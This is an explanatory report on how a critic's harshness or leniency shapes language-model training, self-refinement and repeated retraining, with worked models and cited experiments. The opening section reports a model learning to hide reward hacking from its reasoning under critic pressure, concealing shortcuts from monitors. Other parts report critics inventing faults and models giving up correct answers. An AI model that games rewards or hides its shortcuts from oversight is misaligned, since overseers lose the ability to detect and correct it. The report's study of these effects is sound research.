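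### Penalties for what the critic can see

A policy can also avoid a harsh critic's penalties by hiding the penalised behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

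Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the drop. This evidence comes from one small run that was not used for any production model. If a critic penalises the shortcuts a model admits to, the model can keep its score by not mentioning them, just as it can by refusing tasks when a critic marks down attempts. The penalty also removes evidence that a monitor could have used to catch the shortcuts.

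### How critics learn to find too much fault

A critic can become harsh because its training rewards it for finding faults. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues found that the model's critiques of its own replies were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten replies were still generally less harmful. With each revision, a preference model scored the replies higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. Some of the lost helpfulness was intended, since the prompts were requests for harmful help.

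OpenAI's CriticGPT shows why it is hard to stop a critic from inventing faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the critic, a GPT-4 model trained to help human reviewers by pointing out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Most of the training examples therefore contained a real bug, so a critic that always claimed to find one would usually have been right.

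The contractors were told to favour accurate critiques and mark down trivial complaints. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT did when asked for a critique, but still many more than human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues also found that critics that invented more bugs caught more real ones. Longer lists of complaints were more likely to include the real problem as well as a false one.

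In a simple model of the trade-off, each complaint has a 30% chance of identifying a bug if the program has one, and a 10% chance of inventing a bug in any program. The complaints are independent, and the critic fails every program in which it reports a bug, real or invented. A faulty program counts as caught only when a complaint identifies its real bug.

| Complaints per program | Faulty programs caught | Sound programs failed | Difference |
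|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 19% | 32 points |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 42 points |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 32 points |

The last column is Youden's J as a percentage. Going from two complaints to five makes the critic more informative as well as harsher. Going from five to ten catches few additional bugs but fails many more sound programs. A developer who counted only the bugs caught would still choose ten.

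To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write 28 partial or complete critiques of each program, guided by the reward model. They added a bonus to each critique's reward-model score for every passage it criticised, then selected the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false claims. Without this search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims but sometimes missed problems that ChatGPT caught. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than the models alone, partly because they deleted many of its comments.

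A critic can be useful even when most of its criticisms are minor or wrong. McAleese and colleagues applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings in only 6% of cases. The critiques therefore helped people find errors, but a training procedure that automatically subtracted points for each flagged problem would have penalised many good answers.

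They did not determine which balance produces the best policy, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training, which was too expensive. They also warn that critics can introduce consistent biases into human labels and make the trained policy worse.

### Checking whether the faults exist

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. The developers first trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to an expert's. For a proof that deserved 0.5, it could earn the full reward by giving the right score and citing a gap that did not exist. The developers therefore added a second critic to check whether the faults the verifier listed were real.

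Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with *meta-verification*. Experts rated the verifier's written analyses, and a second model learned from these ratings to judge whether the alleged faults were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward then became

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where each factor lies between 0 and 1. Because the factors multiply, a verifier that gives the right score for an invented reason can lose its whole reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself rated this quality, so part of the gain could reflect the verifier learning its preferences.

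The scores stayed just as accurate, so a developer can overlook the invented faults. These faults would have had little effect on a policy trained only on the scores. But a model that uses the comments to rewrite its work may change a correct step because of an invented fault.

Meta-verification also let the developers search harder for faults without rejecting too many sound proofs. To label new proofs automatically, they generated several analyses of each proof, had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem, and, of those, kept only the ones that most checks confirmed. They assigned a proof a low score if enough of the remaining analyses gave it that score, and a 1 if no legitimate problem remained. They discarded uncertain cases or sent them to experts.

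Suppose each of eight independent analyses has a 30% chance of finding a real flaw in a bad proof and a 10% chance of inventing one in a good proof. If one allegation is enough to reject a proof, the analyses catch 94% of the bad proofs but also reject 57% of the good ones. Suppose the meta-check then confirms 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the invented ones. The system still catches 92% of the bad proofs but rejects only 8% of the good ones. This works because checking a specific allegation is easier than finding a flaw from scratch, as Shao and colleagues observed. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human labelling entirely, and in quality checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

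### When strictness is the safer error

An overly strict critic is still safer than an overly lenient one when wrong rejections only slow learning but the policy can exploit wrong acceptances, as in most of Egashira and colleagues' controlled experiments.

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a direct comparison by Huang and colleagues of a rule-based checker and a fine-tuned language model used as a judge. The checker rejected many correct answers, and the policy trained with it ended up less accurate than it could have been. With the language model as the judge, the policy's true performance began to fall around step 450 while the judge's scores kept rising. The harm from the checker stayed bounded, while the harm from the judge grew with further training.

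Strictness can still noticeably lower a policy's performance. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, which the survey also reports, a policy trained with a checker's natural false rejections reached a final score of 51.8, and correcting those rejections raised the score to 54.5. False rejections can also be concentrated on hard problems, where the policy has the most to learn.

Strictness does less harm when a system can keep producing new attempts. In its most intensive search, DeepSeekMath-V2 stopped working on a proof early only if the proof passed all 64 of the model's own checks. If the checks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catching a particular flaw, a proof with that flaw would pass all 64 about 0.1% of the time. The same rule would reject 47% of sound proofs if each check had a 1% chance of reporting a false error, but the system could then revise the proof or try another.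 Experts confirmed that the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Training with a strict critic also requires a reward scheme that doesn't favor giving up. Shao and colleagues had the policy assess each of its own proofs, and weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof earns at most 0.24 if the policy rates it as a failure, and nothing if the policy rates it as a success. A sound proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. If the verifier is accurate and the policy assesses its work honestly, an attempt can therefore never earn less than giving up, however strict the standard for a complete proof.

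## Self-refinement: how the critic's lean sets where revision ends

Self-refinement doesn't change a model's weights, so a harsh or lenient critic can harm only the answer being revised. The critic affects which drafts the model rewrites and when the model stops. If revision continues long enough, accuracy settles at a level that depends on how often a rewrite fixes a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. The harsher the critic, the higher both rates tend to be.

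### From draft to final answer

The cycle of draft, feedback and rewrite repeats until the feedback contains no corrections or the model reaches a fixed number of rounds. In some variants, the model also scores each new version and keeps it only if the score has gone up.

A lenient critic ends revision too early. Suppose half of 100 drafts are right, and the critic approves 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The model then stops after the first check on about 83 drafts, and 35 of those are wrong. A harsh critic makes the model keep revising drafts that needed no work. If it approves only 60% of the right drafts, the model rewrites the other 20, and each rewrite could introduce an error.

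*MatSciBench* (2025) counted this kind of damage on materials science problems. Five models without extended reasoning reviewed and revised their own answers. The revisions made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a fault that wasn't there. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it.

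Unreliable tests can have the same effect on code. *ExeCRE* (2026) found that two existing revision methods, TextGrad and ConTested, marked many already correct programs for correction. With ConTested, accuracy stayed below that of the unrevised programs throughout. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues on six kinds of task, in which agents damaged work that had been verified as correct when they were told it was faulty.

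### Two rates and a limit

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, reduce the loop to two probabilities. Let *k* be the chance that a right answer stays right in one round, and *f* the chance that a wrong one becomes right. If $x_t$ is the share of right answers after *t* rounds, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t\,k + (1-x_t)\,f$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the repairs. Accuracy stops changing when repairs balance losses, that is, when $(1-x)f = x(1-k)$. Solving for *x* gives the limit:

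$$x_\infty = \frac{f}{1-k+f}$$

In each round, the distance to the limit shrinks by the factor *k* − *f*:

$$x_t = x_\infty - (k-f)^t\,(x_\infty - x_0)$$

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy $x_0$. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by giving Llama3-8B sets of first answers that ranged from 0% to 100% correct, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. Revision therefore lowers accuracy whenever the first drafts are more accurate than the limit.

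The table compares revision under two critics, from a starting accuracy of 50%. The rates are invented for illustration. With the lenient critic, *k* is 0.98 and *f* is 0.10, and with the harsh one, *k* is 0.80 and *f* is 0.40.

| Rounds of revision | Accuracy with lenient critic | Accuracy with harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 65.6% |
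| 5 | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| 6 | 67.9% | 66.6% |
| 10 | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| Limit | 83.3% | 66.7% |

The harsh critic is ahead for five rounds and falls behind in the sixth. A developer who compared the two after three rounds would pick the harsh critic, even though its limit is much lower. That might be the right choice, since rounds cost money. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) formalizes this trade-off by weighing the quality of the final answer against a fixed cost for every round. If a round in the example has to gain at least 2 points to be worth running, revision should stop after two rounds with the harsh critic, at 64.0%, and after six with the lenient critic, at 67.9%.

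After many rounds, the odds that an answer is right approach *f* to 1 − *k*, which is 5 to 1 for the lenient critic and 2 to 1 for the harsh one. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), which uses the same model, notes that most answers therefore end up right whenever a revision is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Even on very hard problems where revision is not more likely to fix than to spoil, a majority vote over several separate runs can pick the right answer, because the wrong runs give many different answers while the right runs all give the same one.

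To see what the critic contributes to these odds, suppose it rejects a share *b* of right answers and catches a share *c* of wrong ones, and the model leaves approved answers alone. A rewrite repairs a rejected wrong answer with probability *r* and spoils a rejected right one with probability *s*. Then *f* = *cr* and 1 − *k* = *bs*, so

$$\frac{x_\infty}{1-x_\infty} = \frac{c}{b}\cdot\frac{r}{s}$$

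If a critic rejects right and wrong answers equally often, *c*/*b* is 1 however harsh it is, and its harshness changes only how fast revision reaches its limit. For an informative critic, the limit depends on how much more often it rejects wrong answers than right ones. Lenient critics can have a high ratio because they reject so few right answers. On the hard runs in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 rejected 64.6% of the failures and 57.0% of the successes, a ratio of 1.1. The more lenient Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 45.5% and 9.3%, a ratio of 4.9. In a revision loop where *r* and *s* were equal, those rates would lead to limits of 53% for GPT-5 and 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

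### Whether the two rates stay constant

All of this assumes that *k* and *f* stay the same in every round. Yang and colleagues measured both rates in a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the real curves. They tested eight models on one dataset and a few models on several others. They show the two rates round by round only for Llama3-8B, and those rates hardly changed. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) reports that Liu and Meng independently used the same two rates to model repeated revision, with experiments that included proprietary models.

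A second test is less informative than its small errors suggest. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted limits with the accuracy that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached on five mathematics benchmarks. The average error was 2.88 points, and on three benchmarks it was at most 0.1. But the paper describes calculating the limit from the changes observed during repeated revision. Once a run has settled, repairs and losses are about equal in number, so the formula returns the run's own average accuracy whether or not the rates are constant.

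Drift is also likely because *k* and *f* are averages over questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model starts with half of each group right. Each round spoils 5% of the right answers in both groups, but it fixes 50% of the wrong answers to easy questions and only 2% of those to hard ones. The first round therefore fixes 26% of all wrong answers. Most of the remaining wrong answers are to hard questions, so *f* drops to 19% in the second round and 14% in the third. A forecast from the first round would put the limit at 84%, but the true limit is 60%, the average of 91% on the easy questions and 29% on the hard ones.

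Wang and colleagues tried to predict the rates separately for each question, but the predictions were too unstable, so they went back to averages for each dataset. They still estimated the starting accuracy for each question, and skipped revision when that estimate already exceeded the limit. The full method reached 93.9% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 88.4% when they removed both this rule and a rule for stopping early. Removing either rule alone left accuracy unchanged.

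The clearest example of these rates changing between revisions comes from a reasoning model. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had 34 models answer 1,000 problems from 11 fields and revise each answer up to four times. A separate model graded every version against a checklist of about ten items. For DeepSeek-R1, the reported changes imply that *k* was 94% and *f* 3% in the first revision, but 57% and 14% in the second. (These figures appear to count checklist items, since only 8% of the model's first answers passed in full.) If the rates had stayed constant, the second revision would have lowered accuracy from 44% to 43%, but it fell to 33%. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning also became 69.7% shorter after the first turn and contained far less checking, so the later rounds had a different and more superficial critic.

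The recursion is therefore more reliable for the next round or two than for the limit after many rounds. Its main practical use may be to show that a critic's effect on right answers matters as much as its effect on wrong ones, which a single accuracy figure hides.

### When the model scores its own revisions

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, were the first to measure the critic's lean inside the loop across several tasks. They ran six models, among them GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA2-7B, through ten rounds of translation, mathematics, and writing with required words. The model kept a new version only if its own feedback rated it higher than the previous one. *Self-bias* is the average amount by which the model's score for its own output exceeds the true score:

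$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the model's score for output *i* and $\theta_i$ is the true one, so a positive bias means leniency. An average can hide a lopsided pattern of errors, so they also measured *distance skewness*, which is 0 when overestimates and underestimates mirror each other and 1 when the model always errs by the same amount in the same direction.

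The models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each minor error lowered the score by one point and each major error by five. A perfect translation scored 0, and the minimum was −25. Most of the true scores came from an automatic metric, but a graduate student also graded 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before and after the ten rounds.

| Model | Human score, before | Human score, after | Own score, before | Own score, after | Bias, before | Bias, after |
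|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 | 9.62 | 17.6 |

Human scores barely moved for two of the models and fell by a point for Gemini, while all three models' scores for their own translations rose to nearly perfect. Gemini's average scores imply a starting bias of about 8.4 rather than the reported 9.62, but the bias increased greatly either way. The human scores come from only one annotator and 50 sentences, so their small changes mean little. The rise in the models' own scores is much too large to be due to the choice of sentences.

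One of the sentences GPT-4 translated was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. Two rewrites changed "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and "added" to "elaborated". GPT-4 then gave its translation a perfect 0, while the human rater still gave it −11.

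The same model could repair the sentence with better feedback. Xu and colleagues gave it the verdicts of InstructScore, an evaluation model that compares a translation with a reference and marks the location, type and severity of each error. The verdicts contained no corrections, but the score human raters gave GPT-4's translation rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. InstructScore had the reference translation, so a critic without one might not help as much.

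Keeping the highest-scored revision can make the bias grow even if the critic never changes. Suppose a draft and ten rewrites are all equally good, and the model's scores for them vary at random. The highest of the eleven scores will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations too high. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect without any rewriting. When LLaMA2-7B picked its favourite from a growing number of its own translations, its bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. The bias can only grow so far because the maximum score is 0, so a translation that deserves −15 can be overrated by at most 15 points. GPT-4 had almost reached this limit after ten rounds.

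A critic can also become less reliable as the work improves. In the writing task, each text had to include about 30 given words. GPT-4 used all of them in about 40% of its first attempts, compared with about 2% for GPT-3.5. Yet GPT-4 overrated its own texts more at first, probably because one missing word is harder to notice than ten. GPT-3.5's bias rose sharply around the fifth round, when its success rate had reached about 20%.

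Xu and colleagues' definition of self-bias doesn't distinguish a preference for one's own text from general leniency. To separate the two, they had models grade the output of another translation system, paraphrase it, and grade the paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini graded the original wording harshly and their own paraphrases more generously, although quality had dropped according to the automatic metric. Ten rounds of self-refinement also made the translations more fluent but not more accurate, so some of the inflated scores may reflect fluency.

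Later work suggests that models may favour their own answers less than they appear to. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared models' preference for their own answers with a baseline that accounts for how well they evaluate in general. This adjustment removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on a mathematics benchmark, but most models still favoured themselves on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The distinction matters less for a revision loop, because a model that can't detect its errors will stop revising too early whether the cause is favouritism or poor evaluation.

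### What newer models do

The 2025 models that Lee and colleagues tested also gained little from criticising themselves. An answer passed only if it met every item on its checklist. The table shows the share of answers that passed at first, after self-refinement, and after revisions in which the models were told which items they had missed.

| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After revision with the missed items |
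|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |

The models could decide when to stop, and on average they stopped around the third or fourth turn, with most answers still failing. They may have been lenient, or they may have stopped because they didn't know what the checklist asked for in the self-refinement runs. In a further run that separates these explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the complete checklist but wasn't told which items it had missed, and it reached 75.8%. So about 44 of the 63 points between its self-refined and fully guided scores came from knowing the checklist, and the other 19 from knowing which items it had missed.

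*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested the effect of the verdict alone by telling five models only whether their first answer was right. The models then kept 97–99.9% of their right answers, which brings *k* close to 1. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary self-reflection, by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points for GPT-4o. The share of wrong answers they fixed varied widely between models. In the recursion, if *k* is exactly 1, accuracy approaches 100% over repeated rounds, provided that the model has some chance of fixing every wrong answer, which isn't true of questions it can't solve at all.

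A plain request to reconsider can act as a harsh critic. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B with "Are you sure?" on school mathematics, its accuracy fell from round to round toward a limit below where it started. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the same question led GPT-5.2 to abandon right answers in four of only 20 cases tested, while some other models abandoned none.

Some newer models are lenient when they judge their own work, and others are harsh. In *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that the supplied text can't answer, GPT-4o approved all the test items it had written, while other models approved 92% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet approved 88% of its own items, while other models approved 97% of Claude's. On a second, more complex set of tasks, the gap widened to 20 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Claude. The models were checking test items,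 not revising answers, but in a revision loop GPT-4o's leniency would tend to end revision early and Claude's harshness would tend to prolong it.

Revision helps in some settings. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models turned logic puzzles into programs and corrected the programs over several rounds, which raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%, though more than a third of the outputs that DeepSeek V3 approved were wrong. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that further rounds kept correcting wrong answers to math problems while spoiling few right ones. But in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy was mostly flat after the first revision, and the meaning of free-form answers drifted in later rounds.

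### Training a critic on the results of its advice

If prompting gives a critic the wrong lean, developers can train it. The obvious method is to reward the critic when the model that receives its criticism, the actor, ends up with a right answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, show that this reward gives the critic a new lean. They kept a 3-billion-parameter actor fixed, trained a critic of the same size on school mathematics problems, and compared three rewards. The first gave 1 if the revised answer was right. The second gave the revised answer's score minus the draft's. The third gave 1 for turning a wrong draft into a right answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the final answer was wrong.

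With the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative, protecting correct drafts but repairing few wrong ones. Their similar effects aren't surprising, since the draft's score is fixed before the critic comments, and subtracting it only shifts every possible reward for that draft by the same amount. With the third reward, the critic became too aggressive, repairing more wrong drafts without getting better at preserving correct ones. In all three cases, it got better at judging either correct or wrong drafts and worse at judging the other kind.

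The critic's lean depends on how it is rewarded. Suppose approval leaves a draft unchanged, while criticism repairs a wrong draft 30% of the time and spoils a right one 50% of the time. If the critic estimates that the draft is right with probability *p*, its expected reward under the first reward is *p* for approving and 0.5*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) for criticising. Criticising gives a higher expected reward only if *p* is below 37.5%. Under the third reward, approving gives 0.2*p* and criticising gives 0.1*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), so criticising is better whenever *p* is below 75%.

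Xi and colleagues solved this by rewarding the verdict directly. In the first stage of training, the critic's only reward was 1 point for correctly stating whether the draft was right. The second stage added the reward for a right final answer, kept a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and penalised the critic for moving away from its first-stage behaviour.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, the actor solved 36.9% without a critic and 44.2% with one trained only on example critiques. With the two-stage critic, it solved 48.6%, and the critic's verdicts were 82.8% accurate, up from 66.5% for the example-trained critic. Dropping the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered the solve rate to 47.3% and verdict accuracy to 77.7%. After the first stage, replacing the second-stage reward with the aggressive one lost only 0.9 points, so the choice between these rewards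 mattered less when the critic could already distinguish right drafts from wrong ones. The method needs problems with known answers, at least during training.

### Training the model that receives the criticism

The other approach is to leave the critic as it is and teach the actor when to give in. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model can abandon a right answer just because someone questions it. When Qwen3-max received feedback on biomedical questions, it corrected 4.65% of all its answers but changed 6.98% from right to wrong, about one in seven of those it had originally got right.

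In ReCrit's training, the model answers a science question, receives a stock comment that opposes, supports or merely queries the answer, and then answers again. The comments contain no information about the solution, and their tone is random, so the model can't learn that criticism always means it was wrong. The reward depends on both answers: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for spoiling a right one, 0.6 for keeping a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong. With the repair and damage rates from the calculation above, revising would raise the expected reward only if the first answer was less than 29% likely to be right, so these weights favour caution about revising.

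The table shows the results as the researchers added parts of the method to a 9-billion-parameter model. The first two columns of figures give the share of all questions whose answers changed, averaged over three benchmarks. *k* and *f* follow from those shares.

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after feedback | *k* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.4% | 0.94 | 0.05 |
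| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.0% | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Reward for each kind of change | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.1% | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| With adjusted weights and more emphasis on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.0% | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| With a separate model that settles the final answer | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.6% | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model correct more wrong answers but also spoil more right ones, and the effects cancelled out. Setting a separate reward for each kind of change roughly doubled the corrections and slightly reduced the number of right answers spoiled. The penalty for leaving a wrong answer wrong had to be small. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections, but at 0.4 the model seemed to favor any change over none, correcting fewer answers and spoiling more.

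The last step gives the best accuracy after one round of feedback, but it nearly triples the number of spoiled answers. If the rates in the last two rows stayed constant over repeated rounds, the version without the extra model would take the lead in the sixth round and approach a limit of 81%, compared with 72% for the version with it. This is an extrapolation, because Xu and colleagues measured only one round, on questions with fixed answers. The drift in DeepSeek-R1's rates is a reason to distrust it. A developer who plans to run many rounds would have to measure *k* and *f* again in the later ones.

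## Repeated retraining and distillation on what the critic accepts

Unlike self-refinement, retraining on accepted answers changes the model's weights, so the critic's influence carries over into the next round's answers. Even a small, constant bias in the critic can therefore change the model substantially over repeated rounds. The size of the change depends mainly on whether each round starts from the same model or from the one the previous round produced.

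### Fixed and moving references

Suppose a policy writes in two equally good styles, each half of the time, and the critic adds a bonus *b* to the score of one of them. Under the best policy with a KL penalty, the odds of the favoured style become

$$\text{odds} = \text{odds}_{\text{ref}} \times e^{\,b/\beta}$$

If the bonus is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the factor is about 1.65 and the favoured style settles at 62%, however many rounds use the same reference. But if the result of each round becomes the reference for the next, the factor applies every time, as in the earlier example of self-praise, and after *t* rounds

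$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \times e^{\,t\,b/\beta}$$

After ten rounds the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, and the favoured style makes up 99.3% of the answers.

A moving reference compounds real differences in quality in the same way. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the favoured style is slightly worse than the other.

| Rounds | Fixed reference, equal quality | Moving reference, equal quality | Moving reference, favoured style worse by 0.03 | Moving reference, favoured style worse by 0.08 |
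|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 55% | 43% |
| 2 | 62% | 73% | 60% | 35% |
| 3 | 62% | 82% | 65% | 29% |
| 5 | 62% | 92% | 73% | 18% |
| 10 | 62% | 99.3% | 88% | 5% |

If the favoured style is worse by 0.03, the bonus outweighs the difference and that style takes over across repeated rounds, though a single round would barely show it. If it is worse by 0.08, the critic still ranks the better style first, and repeated rounds nearly eliminate the favoured style. A moving reference therefore helps when the critic ranks the styles correctly despite its lean, and does harm when it doesn't.

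Changing the coefficient β also affects the two cases differently. Doubling it to 0.2 would lower the final share under a fixed reference from 62% to 56%. Under a moving reference, the share would still reach 99.3%, but in the twentieth round instead of the tenth. Real rounds usually stop short of the optimum, which slows the growth but doesn't cap it.

### Carrying on from the last checkpoint

The closest experimental test of this contrast uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) planted traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone in a small Qwen model. In each later cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, so training favoured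 whatever set the latest model apart from the original.

When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's checkpoint and used it as the reference, the traits grew stronger over the cycles and in some runs became extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew stronger in only one restarted configuration, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and stopped growing after the second cycle. The continued runs also accumulated more training than the restarted ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the moving reference from that of additional updates, though the two usually occur together in practice.

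In the continued runs, a language-model judge usually still rated the answers as coherent, although the sentences had become much shorter. Roe and colleagues consider this their most worrying setting because the model can become more biased while still appearing to work normally.

Answers also grew longer in an older case that used an ordinary reward model. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds. A fixed reward model ranked pairs of answers, and each round's checkpoint became the starting point and reference for the next. By the third round, the average answer was about four times as long as the starting model's and nearly three times as long as GPT-4's.

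On a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's, the model won 57.6% of the time, but only 45.5% after a statistical correction for answer length. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.59 before training to 6.41. Adding a length penalty from the second round on kept answers at about GPT-4's length and raised the corrected win rate to 50.5% and the MT-Bench score to 7.02.

The reward model explains only part of the growth in length, since DPO itself tends to make answers longer. But the penalty changed the training objective in every round, and this led to a better policy with the same reward model. A small correction can offset a small bias when both act in every round.

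### When selection replaces the reward

Retraining on selected outputs follows the same arithmetic, even though nobody sets a β. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed image generators whose users see several versions of a picture and keep one, which becomes training data for the next generator. In their model, a user picks each picture with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where *r* is its reward. With a very large number of candidates, one round multiplies the probability of every picture by $e^{r}$ and rescales. After *t* rounds, the generator is the same as one trained once against the original model with β equal to 1/*t*, so each additional round loosens the tie to the original model.

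Offering fewer candidates slows the process, because with *K* candidates no picture's probability can rise more than *K*-fold in one round. Suppose a style makes up half of the pictures and has a bonus of 0.5. One round raises its share to 62% if users choose from very many pictures, but only to 56% if they choose from two.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the reward keeps rising, and that each round's gain depends on how much the outputs still differ in reward:

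$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward that the original model can reach. Selection raises the average reward only while some outputs score higher than others, and it gradually removes those differences. In the limit, the variance of the reward is zero and the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs. If the selection is biased, those are the outputs that best fit the bias together with everything else the reward measures.

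They illustrated this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, a generator produced 50,000 pictures and was retrained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, nearly all the output became aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. Although this reward did not specify a class, the class proportions became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A developer can therefore bias the selection without intending to.

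Mixing in data from the original source limits the drift. If λ is the ratio of selected to original data, the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds

$$-\log\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr)$$

as long as λ is below 1/(*K* − 1). That condition is strict. It means that selected data must make up less than 1/*K* of the total, or less than a quarter when users choose from four pictures. Beyond that point the drift may still have a limit, but this guarantee doesn't provide one.

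In the two-style example, the outcome depends heavily on how much of each round's data comes from the original model. Suppose selection multiplies the odds of the favoured style by 1.65 in every round. If half the data come from the original model, the favoured style's share settles at 61%, close to the result with a fixed reference. If only a tenth do, it settles at 88%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) similarly found that, on CIFAR-10, a limited amount of real data failed to protect the generator from selections that an adversary had manipulated.

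### Strictness sets the speed, the centre sets the endpoint

A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers works differently from a reward. If it applied a fixed rule and the model copied the accepted answers exactly, the first round would remove everything the rule rejects, leaving nothing for the second to remove. Repeated filtering keeps changing a model only because the model learns a general pattern from the accepted answers instead of copying them exactly. It then produces new variations on that pattern, some of which the verifier rejects.

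Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out where this process ends for linear regression. In each round, the current model generates synthetic data points, a verifier discards some of them, and a new model is fitted to the rest. The verifier has its own idea of the right parameters, which they call its *knowledge centre*, $\theta_c$. It accepts a data point $(x, y)$ if

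$$|y - x^{\top}\theta_c| \le r\,\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

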